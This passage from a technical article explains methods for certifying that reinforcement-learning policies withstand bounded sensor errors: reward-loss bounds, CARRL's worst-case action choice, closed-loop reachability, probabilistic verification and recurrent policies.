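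Runs that separate can still end well, because later actions may correct earlier errors. Suppose a car starts in the centre of its lane and, at each step, steers back by half its measured distance from the centre. If the measurement is wrong by up to 10 centimetres, each command is off by up to 5. The car keeps correcting its old errors, so it never gets more than 10 centimetres from the centre. If the controller measured only the car's movement since the last step, the same 5-centimetre errors could add up to 5 metres after 100 steps.

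### A bound on the lost reward

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the local property to the result of a whole run. Let V(s) be the policy's expected total reward from state s, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size for some discount γ below 1. Let Ṽ(s) be the same quantity when the strongest adversary perturbs every observation, and let R be the largest possible size of a single reward. Then, for every state s,

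V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · (largest total variation distance between any state and any of its neighbours),

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R.

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the adversary, which replaces each true state s with some ν(s) in B(s, ε). The attacked policy then acts like a different policy π′ that sees the true state, with π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)).
2. At every state, the distance between π and π′ is at most the largest distance in the theorem.
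3. An earlier result from policy optimisation limits how far the values of two policies can differ, given the average distance between them over the states that the first one visits. One term covers the change in immediate reward, and a much larger one covers the change in which states come later. Replacing the average with the maximum gives the theorem.

For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802R, so δ = 0.1 gives a bound of 1,980R. But the total reward lies between −100R and 100R, so no adversary can reduce it by more than 200R. The theorem is therefore informative only when δ is below about 0.01.

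The constant is also slightly too small, because its term for immediate reward covers one step instead of the whole run. A counterexample is a policy that earns R at every step unless it makes a wrong move, which changes the reward to −R for that step and all later ones. If γ = 0.5 and the adversary raises the chance of a wrong move from 0 to 0.1 per step, the policy loses 0.73R, but the theorem's bound is 0.6R. The correct constant is 2R/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this is 20,000R, only 1% more than the theorem's constant.

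The pairing argument gives a tighter bound. Two runs that have separated can differ by at most 2R per step, so the loss is at most

2Rδ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)].

In the example with the wrong move, the loss is exactly this large. No better bound is therefore possible from δ, γ and R alone. The table compares the bounds for δ = 0.1, in multiples of R:

| Discount γ | Theorem as printed | Best possible bound | Largest conceivable loss |
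|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1,980 | 183 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 199,800 | 1,982 | 2,000 |

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the best possible bound allows a loss of up to 92% of the maximum. No proof can tighten it for all environments, because in some of them a single wrong move lowers the reward at every later step. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the maximum requires a δ of about 0.001. A useful guarantee at δ = 0.1 therefore requires some knowledge of the environment.

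The theorem also requires the largest distance over all states and all their neighbours. A sampled check can't establish this, because the largest distance in a sample can be far below the true maximum, as it was for policy B. Formal verification can find the maximum for each neighbourhood it covers, but it would have to cover the neighbourhood of every state.

Pedley and colleagues (2025) relax this requirement by averaging the largest distance in each state's neighbourhood over visited states, instead of taking the maximum over all states. If that distance is 1 at 0.1% of visits and zero at the rest, the bound falls from 19,802R to about 20R. However, an average of 0.1 still gives 1,980R, because the multiplier α is the same.

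An engineer could estimate this average by verifying the policy at states sampled from its runs. Since the average has to be around 0.001 to be useful, the estimate has to be at least that precise. With Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 1.5 million states.

The same paper derives a bound from the policy's weights and proves that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, never increases this bound. The title, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, overstates this result. Removing the last ReLU term from policy A lowers the bound, but z then rises to 3 at the corner (1, 1) and the distance there grows from 0.087 to 0.22, so the pruned policy is no longer robust at δ = 0.1.

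### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A controller can use the neighbourhood to choose its action, not only to check whether the action changes. Everett and colleagues did this with CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), which uses a Q-network to estimate the total future reward of each action in a given state. A controller with a Q-network usually takes the action with the highest estimate at the observed state. CARRL instead uses a linear relaxation to compute a lower bound on each action's estimate over the whole neighbourhood, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

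For example, suppose "continue" is worth 0.9 at the observed state but anything from −0.2 to 1.0 within the box, while "brake" is worth 0.7 at the observed state and between 0.6 and 0.8 within the box. The usual rule picks "continue" and CARRL picks "brake". The bounds also certify that braking is worth at most 0.4 less than the best action for the true state, because that action is worth at most 1.0 and braking is worth at least 0.6.

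In CartPole, the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. An attack of size 0.075 reduced the ordinary policy's average reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with a box of radius 0.1 brought it back to 200. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. The attack was a single gradient step aimed at the ordinary policy, though, so an attack designed against CARRL might have done more damage.

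Large boxes made the controller too cautious. In a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent, small boxes reduced collisions and raised the reward, but the reward dropped sharply for radii above about 0.2. At a radius of 2, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues suggest that very cautious actions may have led to states unlike those in training, and that the Q-network's estimates were unreliable in those unfamiliar states.

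CARRL needs the network's weights and the size of the sensor error, but no model of the environment. It relies instead on the Q-network's estimates of future reward, so the certificate is only as accurate as those estimates. The estimates also assume exact observations from the next step onwards, so the certificate bounds the reward lost through one mistaken decision but does not cover a run with errors at every step.

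For Gaussian sensor noise, Everett and colleagues propose a box of two standard deviations, which contains about 95% of the errors on one input. In a run of 200 steps, about nine errors on that input would fall outside the box.

### Following the policy through its environment

Closed-loop reachability analysis covers the policy and its environment together. It starts with a set of possible initial states and bounds the policy's actions over that set, as in ordinary verification. It then uses a model of the dynamics to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats both steps from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for every time step the analysis covered.

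Each step adds to the over-approximation from the step before, so the sets can grow quickly. If the car that steers back by half of its measured offset starts within 1 metre of the lane centre, it is certain to be within about 10 centimetres after ten steps. An interval analysis that treats the car's position and steering as independent would allow offsets of up to 63 metres, because it includes cases where the car steers away from the centre. Keeping the linear relation between position and steering removes the error in this example, but for a neural network the relation is only approximate. Marzari and colleagues note that the method becomes more conservative over longer horizons, and that splitting the sets to keep them precise limits how far it scales.

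A proof about one step can sometimes cover a run of any length. If the car is within 1 metre of the centre, it is within 55 centimetres after the next step, whatever the sensor error, so it never leaves the 1-metre band. Control barrier functions generalise this idea by describing a set of safe states that the system can't leave. For a complex system, someone has to find such a function, often by training another neural network, and then verify that it has the required property.

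All these proofs depend on the model of the dynamics. If the real car slides on ice and the model doesn't include ice, the proof doesn't apply. The total reward of a smoothed policy can be certified without such a model, but the certificate applies only to the noisy version of the policy.

For policies that sample their actions, it makes more sense to bound the probability of failure than to rule failure out. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the state space into regions and use a mixed-integer solver to bound each action's probability within a region. Their model of the environment determines which regions each action can lead to. They then work through the regions, assuming the worst probabilities the bounds allow, to get an upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

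| Task | Steps | Lowest bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | 0 |
| Not running into the car ahead | 7 | 3.1% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 5.7% |

These were typically the longest horizons that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, for networks with two layers of 32 or 64 neurons. On the car task, other settings of the method gave bounds as high as 62%, so the true failure probability may be far below any of these figures.

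The method needs a model that gives the exact next state for every action, and it does not account for sensor errors. One could account for errors of up to ε by extending each region by ε on every side before bounding the action probabilities, but this would loosen the bounds.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy carries an internal memory h from step to step, so its output depends on both the current observation and h. This memory can help the policy cope with sensor errors, for example by averaging several readings. However, a check that changes only the current observation leaves out the effect of earlier sensor errors on h.

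The effect appears even in a controller whose memory is a single number, h. At each step, the controller multiplies h by 0.9, adds the current sensor error x, and brakes with probability sigmoid(1 − h). If h starts at zero, a single error of at most 0.1 changes the braking probability by only about 0.02, well within δ = 0.1. But if the error is 0.1 at every step, h climbs towards 1 and the braking probability falls towards 0.5, which is 0.23 below its error-free value.

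One remedy is to unroll the policy, which means treating several steps as one larger network and perturbing all the observations together. The result can depend on the number of steps. In this example, the controller passes when unrolled over five steps but fails over six.

Another option is to check a whole set of memory states. Marzari and colleagues explain that this set should contain only memories that a real sequence of observations could produce. A simple box around the usual values also contains impossible ones, so a verifier may return counterexamples that could never occur. Which memories are possible depends on the policy's earlier actions and the environment's responses, so checking even a single decision requires a model of the environment or a sample of real runs. Transformer policies raise a similar difficulty because they work from a history of observations whose length can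 vary.
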